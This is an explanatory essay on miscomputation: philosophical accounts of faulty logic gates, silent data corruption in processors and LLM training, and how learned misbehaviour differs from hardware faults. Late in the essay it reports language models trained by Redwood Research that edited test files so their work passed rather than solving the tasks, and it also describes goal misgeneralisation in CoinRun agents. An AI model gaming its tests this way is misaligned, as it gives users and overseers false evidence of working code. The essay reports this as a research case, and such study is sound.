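Dewhurst also argues that the word "miscomputation" groups together problems that need different remedies, since a programmer rewrites faulty code and a technician replaces a faulty part. That is a good reason to use more precise terms when we can, but miscomputation could still exist, just as a flat tyre and an empty fuel tank are both breakdowns even though they need different remedies.

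Dewhurst disagrees with Tucker less than the title of his paper suggests. He accepts that mismatches between actual and proper functions explain what people usually call miscomputation, but he would use the word "computation" only for actual functions, and suspects that Tucker might agree. Both accept that the gate now computes OR and that its maker wanted AND, but they disagree about whether an external standard can make a computation wrong.

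One of Tucker's examples supports the view that a computer can miscompute by correctly computing something else. A child who throws his broccoli across the room when he should be eating it is misbehaving, even if the throw is excellent. Similarly, a gate that computes OR flawlessly is miscomputing if it should be computing AND.

### A disturbance that lasts a nanosecond

Dewhurst's argument about the worn gate assumes that a fault either stops a device from computing or changes the rule that its structure embodies. Some faults don't clearly do either. Suppose a particle of radiation strikes the new gate when its inputs are at 5 and 0 volts. The charge it deposits pushes the output from 0 to 5 volts for a nanosecond, and a memory cell stores a 1. Afterwards the gate is unchanged, with a threshold of 7.5 volts.

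*Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* distinguishes a fault from an error. A fault causes an error only if the output violates the specification. Otherwise, the computation has masked the fault. If both of the gate's inputs had been at 5 volts, the output would have been 5 volts even without the strike, so the strike would not have caused an error. It would have caused one for the other three combinations of inputs.

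Dewhurst could say that the gate stopped computing for a nanosecond. During the strike, its output would have been 5 volts whatever its inputs were, as with the jammed device. The rest of the machine then correctly processed a bad digit, which fits the programmers' saying he quotes, "garbage in, garbage out". This account is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the stored 1 is garbage. The natural answer is that the gate would have output 0 if nothing had struck it, but that already treats 0 as the correct output.

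In other disturbances the gate still responds to its inputs. Suppose an electrical disturbance lowers the threshold to 2.5 volts for a nanosecond. The gate would still have given 0 volts if both inputs had been at 0, so by the test that excluded the jammed device, it has not stopped computing. Dewhurst could say that it computed OR for that nanosecond. But he also holds that a component must have a sufficiently stable causal structure to count as computational, and a structure that lasts a nanosecond is hardly stable. If the gate had no time to acquire a new rule, it seems to have broken the rule it followed before and after the disturbance, which would be a miscomputation by the standard of its own structure.

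He might reply that the gate's real rule was never AND, but a noisy version of it. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* describes computations as relations that can pair one input with several outputs, which allows this. If a gate goes wrong once in a billion operations, its relation pairs the inputs 1 and 0 with both 0 and 1, so neither output violates it. In the survey, identifying errors requires a separate relation, the specification, which developers and users provide.

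The noisy rule causes a further problem for Dewhurst. Particles strike worn gates too, so a worn gate would compute only a noisy version of OR. To say that it computes OR, he has to ignore its rare departures from OR. But if we may ignore rare departures when deciding which rule a gate embodies, the gate can depart from its rule. Brief disturbances are therefore a more serious problem for Dewhurst than permanent wear.

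Tucker sets such cases aside by assuming that a system always manifests its dispositions when the right inputs trigger them. This assumption excludes what he calls masking and performance error. By masking he means outside interference with a disposition, such as padding that keeps a glass from breaking, rather than a fault that does no harm. He calls the assumption harmless because any adequate theory must allow a device to miscompute while manifesting its dispositions.

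The assumption is harmless for explaining wear, but it leaves his definition incomplete. He defines miscomputing as manifesting a computational structure that the system should not have, but the gate struck by a particle has the structure it should have. Piccinini's 2007 definition, which compares the actual output with the one the function requires, fits this case much better. The new gate computes AND, as designed, but it gave 1 for the inputs 1 and 0, where AND requires 0.

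### Usual behaviour as the standard

If a gate can break a rule that its own structure embodies, perhaps errors don't require an external standard. We could define a device's correct output as the one its stable dispositions would produce without interference. Under that definition, even a machine that nobody designed could make errors.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Klein (2008) a dispositional account of computing, on which a physical transition carries out a step of a computation only if it manifests a disposition of the system. This excludes the rock in the morning sun, which warms up because of the sun and not because of a disposition of its own. It also seems to exclude the gate's output during the particle strike, if we count the strike as interference with the gate's disposition. The account could then explain why the strike interrupted the computation. But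 an interruption is not necessarily an error, since a river that floods departs from its usual course without making one.

Kripke's objection to ideal conditions applies here too, because we have to decide what counts as interference. The gate is also disposed to put out 5 volts when a particle strikes it. We can't exclude this disposition just because particles come from outside the gate, since its power supply and inputs do too. If somebody used the gate to detect radiation, the strike would be an input and 5 volts would be the correct output.

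We might instead use whatever the device does most often as the standard. Suppose a cracked joint makes a gate compute AND when it is cool and OR when it is warm. If the gate is warm for 6 hours a day, this standard makes AND correct. If the owner moves the machine to a hotter room, where the gate is warm for 18 hours a day, OR becomes correct, and the cool gate's outputs are errors whenever they differ from OR. An owner who needs AND would say that the gate now makes more errors.

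Usual behaviour is still good evidence of what a device should do. An engineer who sees a gate give 0 for the same inputs a billion times and then give 1 once has reason to suspect the 1, because what a gate does nearly all the time is usually what people built it to do. But this reasoning relies on what the makers probably wanted.

### Fresco and Shagrir's dilemma

Fresco and Shagrir pose their dilemma for norm-based accounts of computing. If the norm is to compute a specific function, the worn gate seems not to compute, and if the norm is to compute some function or other, the gate seems not to miscompute. They conclude that explaining miscomputation is not trivial, and they examine some possible ways to avoid the dilemma.

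The case of the specific norm depends on the idea that a system computes only if it complies with its norm. A defender of a norm-based account could require only that the system be subject to the norm, just as a heart is supposed to pump blood and is still a heart when it fails to do so. But a heart in cardiac arrest is not pumping. By analogy, a broken computer might still be a computer without computing, and we would still have to explain why the worn gate counts as computing.

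Tucker's main account avoids the dilemma because it doesn't make computing depend on a norm. The worn gate computes OR because of its internal dispositions, and a separate norm makes this a mistake. Dewhurst accepts that the gate computes without miscomputing, which is much like the conclusion that follows from the general norm. The dilemma therefore matters most to people who, like Piccinini, want norms to help explain why some things compute and others don't.

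### Two norms for one gate

One way to avoid the dilemma while keeping norms is to apply both a general and a specific norm to the gate. The general norm, to compute something, would determine whether the gate computes, and the specific norm, to compute AND, would determine whether it makes an error. Tucker's quasi-individualism suggests such a solution, although he proposed it to avoid saying that solar systems compute. His three devices show how it would work.

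| Output for the inputs 0 and 0 | Does the device compute some function? | Does it compute the function it should? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 volts | Yes | Yes | It computes correctly |
| 9 volts | Yes, if its outputs still depend on its inputs | No | It miscomputes |
| Nothing | No | No | It malfunctions without computing |

The general norm follows from the specific one, because a gate that should compute AND should compute something. The general norm may still look artificial, since nobody orders a gate that computes just any function. But somebody who owes £10 and pays £5 has likewise paid something, though not what they owed. A gate can therefore be subject to both norms at once, so we no longer have to choose between them to resolve the dilemma.

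We would still have to say what satisfies the general norm. Tucker mentions a system whose voltages and temperatures both follow regular patterns. A quasi-individualist could say that the system computes only with the kind of state it has the function of computing with. For a gate, the maker has already specified voltages. The question would be harder to decide for a brain, because nobody has specified which physical states should count.

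Requiring outputs to depend on inputs also has an odd consequence. The gate's input voltages add up to 0, 5 or 10, and its threshold can drift up or down.

| Threshold (volts) | Outputs for sums of 0, 5 and 10 | Function, if 5 volts means 1 | Rows of the AND table that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 5, 5, 5 | Always 1 | 3 |
| Between 0 and 5 | 0, 5, 5 | OR | 2 |
| Between 5 and 10 | 0, 0, 5 | AND | 0 |
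| Above 10 | 0, 0, 0 | Always 0 | 1 |

If the threshold drifts down to 2.5 volts, the gate miscomputes on Tucker's account. If it drifts up to 11 volts, the gate gets only one row wrong, but its normal inputs can never change its output, so by the test for the jammed device it isn't computing at all. The first gate therefore counts as computing even though it gets more rows wrong. A mathematician would count "always 0" as one of the 16 functions of two inputs. An engineer would replace either gate because its threshold had drifted, so the line between miscomputing and not computing matters less in practice than the debate suggests.

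We can avoid the dilemma for brief disturbances without a second norm if we allow that a system can comply with its norm imperfectly. A pianist who misses a note is still playing the sonata, and the missed note is a mistake in it. Similarly, the gate struck by a particle can count as computing AND if it gives the right output on billions of other occasions. The permanently worn gate is more like a pianist who plays a different piece. It isn't computing AND with a few mistakes, so we need both norms to explain why it computes and why its output is wrong.

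Some devices are in between. The eight-digit adder with the snapped connection between its lower and upper four digits is wrong only when there is a 1 to carry between them. The lower four digits of the two inputs can form 256 combinations, and 136 of them produce no carry, so the damaged adder is right for about 53% of all inputs. We could describe it as adding eight-digit numbers unreliably or as adding two pairs of four-digit numbers perfectly, and only the second description requires both norms to explain its errors.

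## Faulty processors in data centres, 2021 to 2026

Like the damaged adder, many of the faulty processors that engineers have found in data centres are right for some inputs and wrong for others. They return a wrong number for a few calculations, or only now and then, without reporting a problem. To find them, engineers need to know the right number, or at least have a reason to distrust the one they got.

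### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines failure, error and fault, three terms engineers often use to describe breakdowns. A system's function is what people intend it to do. A failure occurs when the service the system delivers departs from what its function requires. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. The table applies these terms to the machine with the safety door and the worn gate.

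| Term | Example | Why the term applies |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The gate's threshold has drifted to 2.5 volts | The drift can cause an error |
| Error | The gate's output wire is at 5 volts instead of 0 | The voltage can lead to a failure |
| Failure | The motor starts with the door open | People intended the motor to start only with the door shut |

The fault is dormant while the gate's two inputs are equal, because AND and OR then give the same output. It becomes active when the inputs differ. Even then the error may do no harm, for instance if the motor's power is off. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* uses "error" more narrowly, for outputs that violate the specification.

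A fault causes an error and an error causes a failure, but a fault is defined in terms of error, and an error in terms of failure. The drift is a fault because it can cause an error, and the voltage is an error because it can lead to a failure. All three terms therefore depend on what people intended the machine to do. The gate also has its own function, so its 5-volt output is a failure of the gate as well as a possible cause of failure in the machine.

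Avižienis and colleagues judge failures by the intended function, not by the written specification, which may describe that function badly. They accept that this can make failures "subjective and disputable". They classify manufacturing defects as natural faults, separate from human design mistakes, whereas Dewhurst treated both as design errors. Their classification is more useful for a chip that dust has damaged at the factory, because another chip of the same model would work.

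### Wrong results without a warning

Silent data corruption occurs when a processor returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) explains that most system software relies on processors to stop when they fail, but that Google had observed wrong results from processors that had passed their manufacturing tests. Google found a few faulty cores (a core is one of the separate processing units on a chip) per several thousand machines. One core made an error when it encrypted data and a matching error when it decrypted them. It therefore recovered its own data correctly, but any other core decrypted them into gibberish.

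Facebook (now Meta) reported the same problem that year. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes tests on hundreds of thousands of machines that found hundreds of faulty processors, which suggests a rate of very roughly one in a thousand. Neither company's figure includes faults that its tests missed.

Meta's main example began with missing files. Before decompressing a file, a program calculated its size. On one machine the calculation sometimes gave 0 for a file that wasn't empty, so the program never wrote that file to the database. The machine's logs showed nothing unusual. Engineers eventually traced the problem to core 59 of one processor, which made mistakes when raising numbers to certain powers. The table gives some of the processor's results, rounded down to whole numbers.

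| Calculation | Result from the faulty processor | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1³ | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1⁵² | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1⁵³ | 0 | 156 |
| 1.1⁷⁸ | 1,692 | 1,692 |
| 1.1¹⁰⁷ | 32,809 | 26,854 |

The fault was the defect in core 59, the error was the 0 in the program's memory, and the failure was the missing file. The engineers found them in reverse order. They had to reduce about 430,000 lines of machine-level code to 60 before they could reproduce the mistake efficiently.

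Earlier research had focused on brief disturbances caused by radiation. Dixit and colleagues found that the faults they studied were reproducible and far more common than simulations of such disturbances had suggested. They attribute faults of this kind to manufacturing defects, early failures and wear, among other causes.

### Corruption during the training of language models

Training a large language model can use thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for months. The GPUs repeatedly adjust the model's weights and combine their results, so one wrong number can spread to the whole model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta, which attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google, which estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

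In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a longer record from ByteDance. They monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident in about 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure in training, so a company that counted only interruptions would have missed most of them.

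Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both servers in a pair trained the same model on the same data, with every operation in a fixed order. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the faulty server's results with the healthy server's after each stage of the calculation, so that errors could not accumulate. The worst server got about 2.9% of the numbers wrong in one type of calculation. Three of the faulty servers made no errors in this experiment, but all 15 produced at least a tiny discrepancy in another experiment.

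The effects on the models were often small. In a single training step, the faulty servers changed the gradient, which determines how to adjust the weights, by at most about 5% of its size. Over longer runs, the weights drifted away from those on the healthy servers, while the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, stayed similar. But when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the loss suddenly rose on some faulty servers, and in some cases this ruined the weights.

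The drifting weights are hard to classify. Some of the arithmetic behind them was wrong, but nobody had specified what the final weights should be, and a model with different weights may do its job equally well. In the engineers' terms, the computation contained errors, but perhaps the model did not fail. A working processor that later runs the model will use the altered weights, so a hardware fault can affect the model's learned behaviour.

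This study selected servers that had already failed tests, so we can't use it to estimate how common such servers are. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters, 13 of which were found during training. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after around a year. In one investigation, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved point. The loss rose sharply in six of the runs, but at different steps, which made a programming mistake less likely.

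*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, an Amazon study on real faulty hardware, found that the damage silent data corruption did to a model was strongly related to how stable the training was. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, introduced intermittent faults into the training of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults caused brief jumps in the loss, and others caused lasting changes to the weights. Repeating the latest training step whenever a detector flagged a suspicious update largely prevented the damage. These were controlled experiments on fairly small models, and repeating a step would not help on a processor that makes the same mistake every time.

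### How engineers find a faulty processor

The most direct test of a processor is a calculation with a known answer. Meta compares its processors' results with stored reference values, and the cloud provider in the study by Ma and colleagues runs a short training job whose correct output it has computed in advance. This works only if the stored answers are right and the test includes an input that triggers the fault. For example, testing core 59 with 1.1⁵² but not 1.1⁵³ would have missed the fault.

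Zheng and colleagues report that standard tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests on eight faulty machines, and the tests identified only two. The eight machines had already passed ByteDance's screening, so their faults were probably harder to find than most.

Engineers can also repeat a calculation on the same processor. Training software often does this anyway, discarding intermediate results to save memory and recomputing them later. Lei and colleagues' system compares short fingerprints of both sets of results, and found 12 of the 18 incidents this way. This check tests only whether the results are consistent, so Core 59 would pass, since it gave 0 for 1.1⁵³ every time. Google's faulty core would likewise pass a test in which it encrypted a file, decrypted it and compared the result with the original.

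Lei and colleagues report that all their incidents were irregular, meaning that the same program on the same faulty GPU sometimes ran correctly. Their system confirms a fault by comparing two runs of a calculation, so it may have missed GPUs that always made the same mistake. Zheng and colleagues compared GPUs with one another and found some that went wrong on every repetition and others that did so as rarely as once in 100 million.

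Comparing processors requires a healthy one as the reference. Both processors must also do the arithmetic in the same order, because rounding can make the result depend on the order. Suppose two processors keep three significant digits and add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. One starts with 100 + 0.4, rounds the result to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. The other starts with 0.4 + 0.4, gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds the result to 101. The results differ even though neither processor is faulty.

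Zheng and colleagues found that running a training job on 128 GPUs instead of 64 changed the loss by more than a faulty GPU did. ByteDance therefore keeps the order of operations the same throughout training, so that healthy GPUs should produce bit-for-bit identical results. If two groups of GPUs still produce different results, the engineers add a third group to find out which is faulty.

A further method, which Lei and colleagues also use, checks results against a law of algebra. GPUs spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If **1** is a column of ones, then multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows, and for any matrices A and B of suitable sizes

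(AB)**1** = A(B**1**).

The left side adds up each row of the finished product, while the right side adds up each row of B and then multiplies A by those sums, which takes far less work than computing the product again. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a fault changed 22 to 23, the first row would add up to 42 instead of 41, and the check would fail.

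The standard here is mathematics and the assumption that the GPU should be multiplying A by B. The check would miss two mistakes in the same row that cancelled out, such as 18 and 23 instead of 19 and 22. It also has to allow for rounding, so it can miss a small mistake. Lei and colleagues reduce this problem by adding up the numbers before the GPU rounds them to its less precise output format.

### Agreement and correctness

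If a calculation has exactly one correct result and two processors give different results, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't prove that the hardware is at fault, however. Lei and colleagues describe an alarm that turned out to come from a bug in the training software, which had written data to the wrong part of the memory.

Agreement between chips is weaker evidence that a result is correct, because chips with a shared design flaw, such as the one in the Pentium, all produce the same error. The table compares the methods on three kinds of defect.

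| Defect | Known answers | Repetition on the same chip | Comparison with a healthy chip of the same model | Algebraic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip always gives the same wrong result for a certain input | Finds it if the test includes that input | Misses it | Finds it if both chips receive that input | Finds it unless the mistakes cancel out or are too small |
| One chip occasionally gives a wrong result | Finds it if the chip goes wrong during the test | Finds it if the results differ | Finds it if the chip goes wrong during the comparison | Finds it on the same conditions as above, if the chip goes wrong during a check |
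| Every chip of the model gives the same wrong result for a certain input | Finds it if the test includes that input and the answer came from a reliable source | Misses it | Misses it, because no chip of the model is healthy for that input | Finds it unless the mistakes cancel out or are too small |

The source of the known answers matters for the last defect, because answers obtained by running the test on chips of the same model will contain the flaw too. Ma and colleagues use the term "ground truth" for matching results from servers that had passed the provider's tests. This is reasonable for measuring the effects of individual defects. But if those servers had all shared a design flaw, the "ground truth" would have included the resulting errors, and a server that happened to give the right answer would have counted as corrupted.

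Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that comparing GPUs can't resolve a case where all of them are wrong in the same way. They would then use machines known to be good and the manufacturer's tests, but they consider such a case unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and independent. That is a good reason not to worry about identical wear, but it doesn't apply to a design flaw.

For design faults that occur reliably, Avižienis and colleagues instead recommend that separate teams design systems for the same function. Agreement between two such systems is better evidence of correctness than agreement between two copies of one system. But both teams could follow the same mistaken specification. If the specification for a car park machine set a daily charge when the owner wanted an hourly one, two independently designed machines would agree on the wrong price.

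Agreement is therefore evidence that an output is correct, but it is not what makes the output correct.

### Which faults give a processor a new rule

Dewhurst argued that a damaged device correctly follows a new rule. Core 59 fits this description quite well. It gave the same wrong results for the same inputs, so it reliably computed a function that equals the ordinary power function for some inputs and differs from it for others, although nobody would have wanted that function.

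Many of the faulty GPUs fit less well, even though their defects were permanent. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. One number in the result should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰, and usually was, but the GPU occasionally returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. A function gives one output for each input, so no function of the two matrices could give all these results.

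Dewhurst could say that the GPU's rule also depends on conditions such as temperature, which can affect whether a defective chip goes wrong. With enough detail, the GPU's behaviour might turn out to be regular. But the rule describing it would be a physical law rather than a rule for processing digits, because temperature is not one of the digits the GPU receives or stores. It is simpler to say that the GPU still has its original rule and sometimes breaks it.

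The defective part may also be very small. In another GPU, Lei and colleagues traced the mistakes to one of the chip's many execution units. The matrix circuits in this unit gave wrong results, while other circuits there handled the same inputs correctly. The GPU's result therefore depended on which circuits did the work, though we could say that the matrix circuits themselves had acquired a new rule.

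Even finding out what a damaged processor is disposed to do can be difficult. When Zheng and colleagues added code to record a calculation's intermediate results, two faulty GPUs made fewer mistakes, probably because the extra code changed the timing. They also report that a faulty GPU's error rate usually rises with age. A GPU that at first goes wrong once in a million operations may eventually go wrong every time. If its wrong results were consistent, it would fit Dewhurst's description, but it need not have switched from one rule to another on a particular day.

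A one-off disturbance, such as a particle strike, fits the description worst. Repeating the calculation is enough to correct the result, whereas a processor with a permanent defect has to come out of service even if its next result is right. Lei and colleagues restarted one GPU with a memory fault, and it then passed every test, but the fault came back a month later. The engineers concluded that the defect had been there all along, although we would have to say the GPU had recovered if we went only by its outputs during the tests.

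## How unintended learned behaviour differs from a fault, 2022 to 2026

An engineer who suspects a GPU is faulty can compare its results with those of a working one. When a trained model does something its developers never wanted, this comparison usually shows no difference, because a working GPU running the same weights will produce the same behaviour. So if the behaviour is an error, it must be one for some reason other than faulty arithmetic.

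### The layers of a trained system

The video game CoinRun, which Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is a convenient example. The player's character starts at the far left of a level and has to collect a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level.

The player is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on its weights. In reinforcement learning, the network plays many levels while a training process adjusts the weights to make moves that led to a reward more likely. Researchers call the trained player an agent. An error can arise at any of six layers.

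| Layer | In CoinRun | Possible error | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The circuits that run the network | A worn circuit changes a digit | The chip's specification |
| Arithmetic | The sums and products that the network requires | 2 × 3 comes out as 7 | Mathematics, with an allowance for rounding |
| Weights | The numbers that determine the agent's move for each screen | The file contains 0.8 where training ended with 0.3 | The record of the training run |
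| Training process | The program that adjusts the weights, and the levels it uses | The program adjusts the weights in the wrong direction | The plan for the training run |
| Training objective | A reward for the coin and for nothing else | A programmer rewards collisions by mistake | What the designers wanted to reward |
| Designers' intention | The agent should collect the coin | The designers misunderstood what their client wanted | What the client wanted |

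The weights differ from the other layers because nobody decided what they should be. An engineer can check that a file contains the number that training produced, such as 0.3, but no document specifies what that number should have been. The engineer can criticise the 0.3 itself only by criticising what the agent does with it, using a standard that comes from the training objective or the designers.

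### A replication test

To distinguish a hardware fault from learned behaviour, an engineer can save the model's weights and exact inputs, then rerun the model on hardware that has passed its tests. If a game-playing agent jumped into a monster because of a worn circuit, it will choose a different move on the tested hardware, but if it jumped because it had never met such a monster in training, it will jump again.

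The test has limits because working computers can disagree when they round differently. For example, the processors that kept three significant digits got either 100 or 101 when they added 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Suppose this sum is the agent's score for moving right, its score for moving left is 100, and it moves left when the scores are equal. The agent will then go left on one computer and right on the other, although neither computer is faulty.

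Language models also choose words partly at random. If an engineer can't keep the random numbers and the order of the arithmetic the same between runs, she has to compare rates instead of single outputs. If a model breaks a rule in 40 of 100 runs on one machine and 43 of 100 on another, the tendency probably comes from its weights. If it broke the rule in only 2 of 100 runs on the second machine, she would have good reason to examine the hardware.

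An agent's moves also affect its later inputs. One different move at the start of a level changes the screens that follow, so comparing whole games can make a tiny discrepancy look large. Giving both computers the same recorded screens avoids this problem.

Behaviour that persists on the second computer isn't always learned. Both chips may have the same design flaw, as all the early Pentiums did, or both computers may run the same faulty program. The weights file may also have been damaged before it was copied. The test helps to locate the cause of a behaviour, but it can't show that the behaviour is wrong, because desired behaviour also persists on sound hardware.

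### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, final version 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

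The researchers use "intended objective" for the reward used in training and "behavioural objective" for the reward the agent seems to pursue. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent acts competently in new surroundings but earns little reward, because its behavioural objective differs from the intended one. If the agent gets stuck or dies, that is a capability failure instead.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that something with a goal produced the path, and the other is that an arbitrary set of responses did. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward in the test and, on average over the agent's paths,

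p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ),

where p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path on the first explanation, averaged over possible goals, and p_dev(τ) is its probability on the second. The researchers calculated both for a character moving around a small grid. When it went efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the negative logarithm of the probability was 14.1 with a goal and 30 without one. Lower values mean higher probabilities, so the path looked goal-directed. When a character got lost because its starting point had changed, the values were 72 and 69, which slightly favoured the explanation without a goal.

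This definition resembles the two-norm answer to Fresco and Shagrir's dilemma. The agent pursues something other than what it should, much as the worn gate computes something other than what it should. Comparing probabilities establishes only that the agent pursues something. The definition's requirement of a low reward supplies the standard for what the agent should pursue, and the researchers chose that reward.

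Several results support their description of what the agent had learned. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably in the test. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. Faulty processors are very unlikely to explain behaviour that separate teams reproduced and then removed by moving the coins during training.

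The behaviour also depends on the training method. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an ordinary agent again failed to learn the right goal, but an agent that used a different algorithm went for the coin. The second agent kept learning in the new levels, though it received no information about rewards there.

Different parts of a single agent may learn different wrong goals. These agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated the reward to come. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to give the wall a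 high value.

Another experiment shows how little training may do to define correct behaviour. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which it had to cross the line to get there. Choosing the gem was an error if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but correct if they wanted it to seek yellow things. Designers who had thought only about yellow lines might have had no preference between the two.

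### What the accounts of computing imply about the coin

On Chalmers's mapping account, the computer that runs the agent implements the network with its trained weights. Its voltages go through the right transitions for every screen, including the ones where the agent runs past the coin. The account therefore implies that there is no error at the chip and arithmetic layers, and it does not address the layers above them.

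On Horsman and colleagues' account, whether the output is an error depends on which calculation the user wants. The result is right for a researcher who wants to know what this network does with a certain screen, but wrong for someone who wants a route to the coin. In the second case, the weights don't match the user's intention, and the remedy is to change the weights, because she still wants a route to the coin.

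A semantic account applies more easily to the critic than to the actor, because moving right isn't a statement and can't be false. The critic's output is supposed to represent future reward. A coin beside the agent makes 10 points almost certain, while an empty corner doesn't, yet the critic gave the two nearly the same value. At least one of those values must be false, and the false representation comes from the weights. But the critic's output tracked closeness to the wall very well. To explain why it represents reward instead, a defender of the semantic account would probably say that training adjusts the critic to predict reward, which again relies on what the critic is for.

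Piccinini's mechanistic account treats functions as contributions to people's goals, so the agent's function is to collect coins, and it fails to do so. But no part of it has broken. Every copy runs past the coin, so replacing one copy with another wouldn't help, which indicates a design error. The error is in the training process, because the coin was always at the end of the training levels. The agent resembles Garson's example of a child from an abusive home, who learned to cope with surroundings that then changed.

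A mechanistic account that defines functions by selection gives a less obvious verdict, because it depends on what the training selected.

### Training as selection

Defenders of teleological theories of mental content usually accept that a process similar to natural selection can also give a thing its function, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that training is a kind of artificial selection. They say a trained model's weights encode the functions that training selected for, much as an animal's structure encodes the functions that evolution selected for.

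This standard can conflict with what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained on programming tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed a set of tests, and both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. A customer who wanted working programs would call this a failure. But if training confers functions, editing the files is a function of these models, because that behaviour explains why their weights have the values they do.

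Redwood, however, was trying to produce cheating models for researchers to study. The models work by its standard, but a company that had obtained the same weights by accident would have a defective product. The training history would be the same in both cases, so it can't explain why only one organisation is satisfied.

The standards of selection and intention conflict less in CoinRun, because the training objective matched what the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues use this match to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a misspecified reward. A model trained on a misspecified reward scores highly while doing something unwanted, whereas a model that misgeneralises its goal scores poorly even by the reward used in training. The two standards therefore clearly conflict only when the reward is misspecified.

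It is hard to say what the training in CoinRun selected. The agent earned points by touching the coin, and moving right helped only because the coin was to the right. If we treat the agent like the heart, whose function is to pump and not to thump, its function is to get the coin, and running past the coin is an error. But we could also say that training selected the tendency to move right, since that is what changed in the network. Millikan and Neander disagreed in a similar way about whether a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake.

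Language models complicate matters further because developers usually train them in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that it is difficult to find a function in this stage that concerns the world rather than words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), however, argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models also trained with human feedback can have the causal and historical relations to the world that meaning requires. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise treats a system's training history as a promising basis for saying what counts as success for it.

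Suppose that most pre-training text wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. By the standard of pre-training, "Sydney" is a good prediction. If human raters then reward true answers, the later training makes "Sydney" an error. But if the raters also believe that Sydney is the capital, they will reward it, and both stages of training will favour a false answer.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that a language model's selection history is connected to the world only through the raters. He argues that theories of meaning based on selection became credible because of animals that had to feed and flee, and that they lose their force when the selection is for acceptable language. The example of Sydney supports him to some extent. A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry whatever anyone thinks, but a model that gives a wrong answer loses reward only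 if the raters or their records are right.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that later training can change a model's function. Its example is Play-Doh, a wallpaper cleaner that children started to play with. The manufacturer then sold it as a toy and adapted it for play. The comparison is a good reason not to judge a chatbot only by how well it predicts text. But the manufacturer's intention and the process of improving the product changed together, so the example doesn't show which of them gave Play-Doh its new function.

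### What people deploy a model to do

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that intentions are the better basis for the functions of AI systems. It defines a system's deployment function as whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, even if it was trained to do something else. If the chatbot says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it has failed, regardless of what its raters believed.

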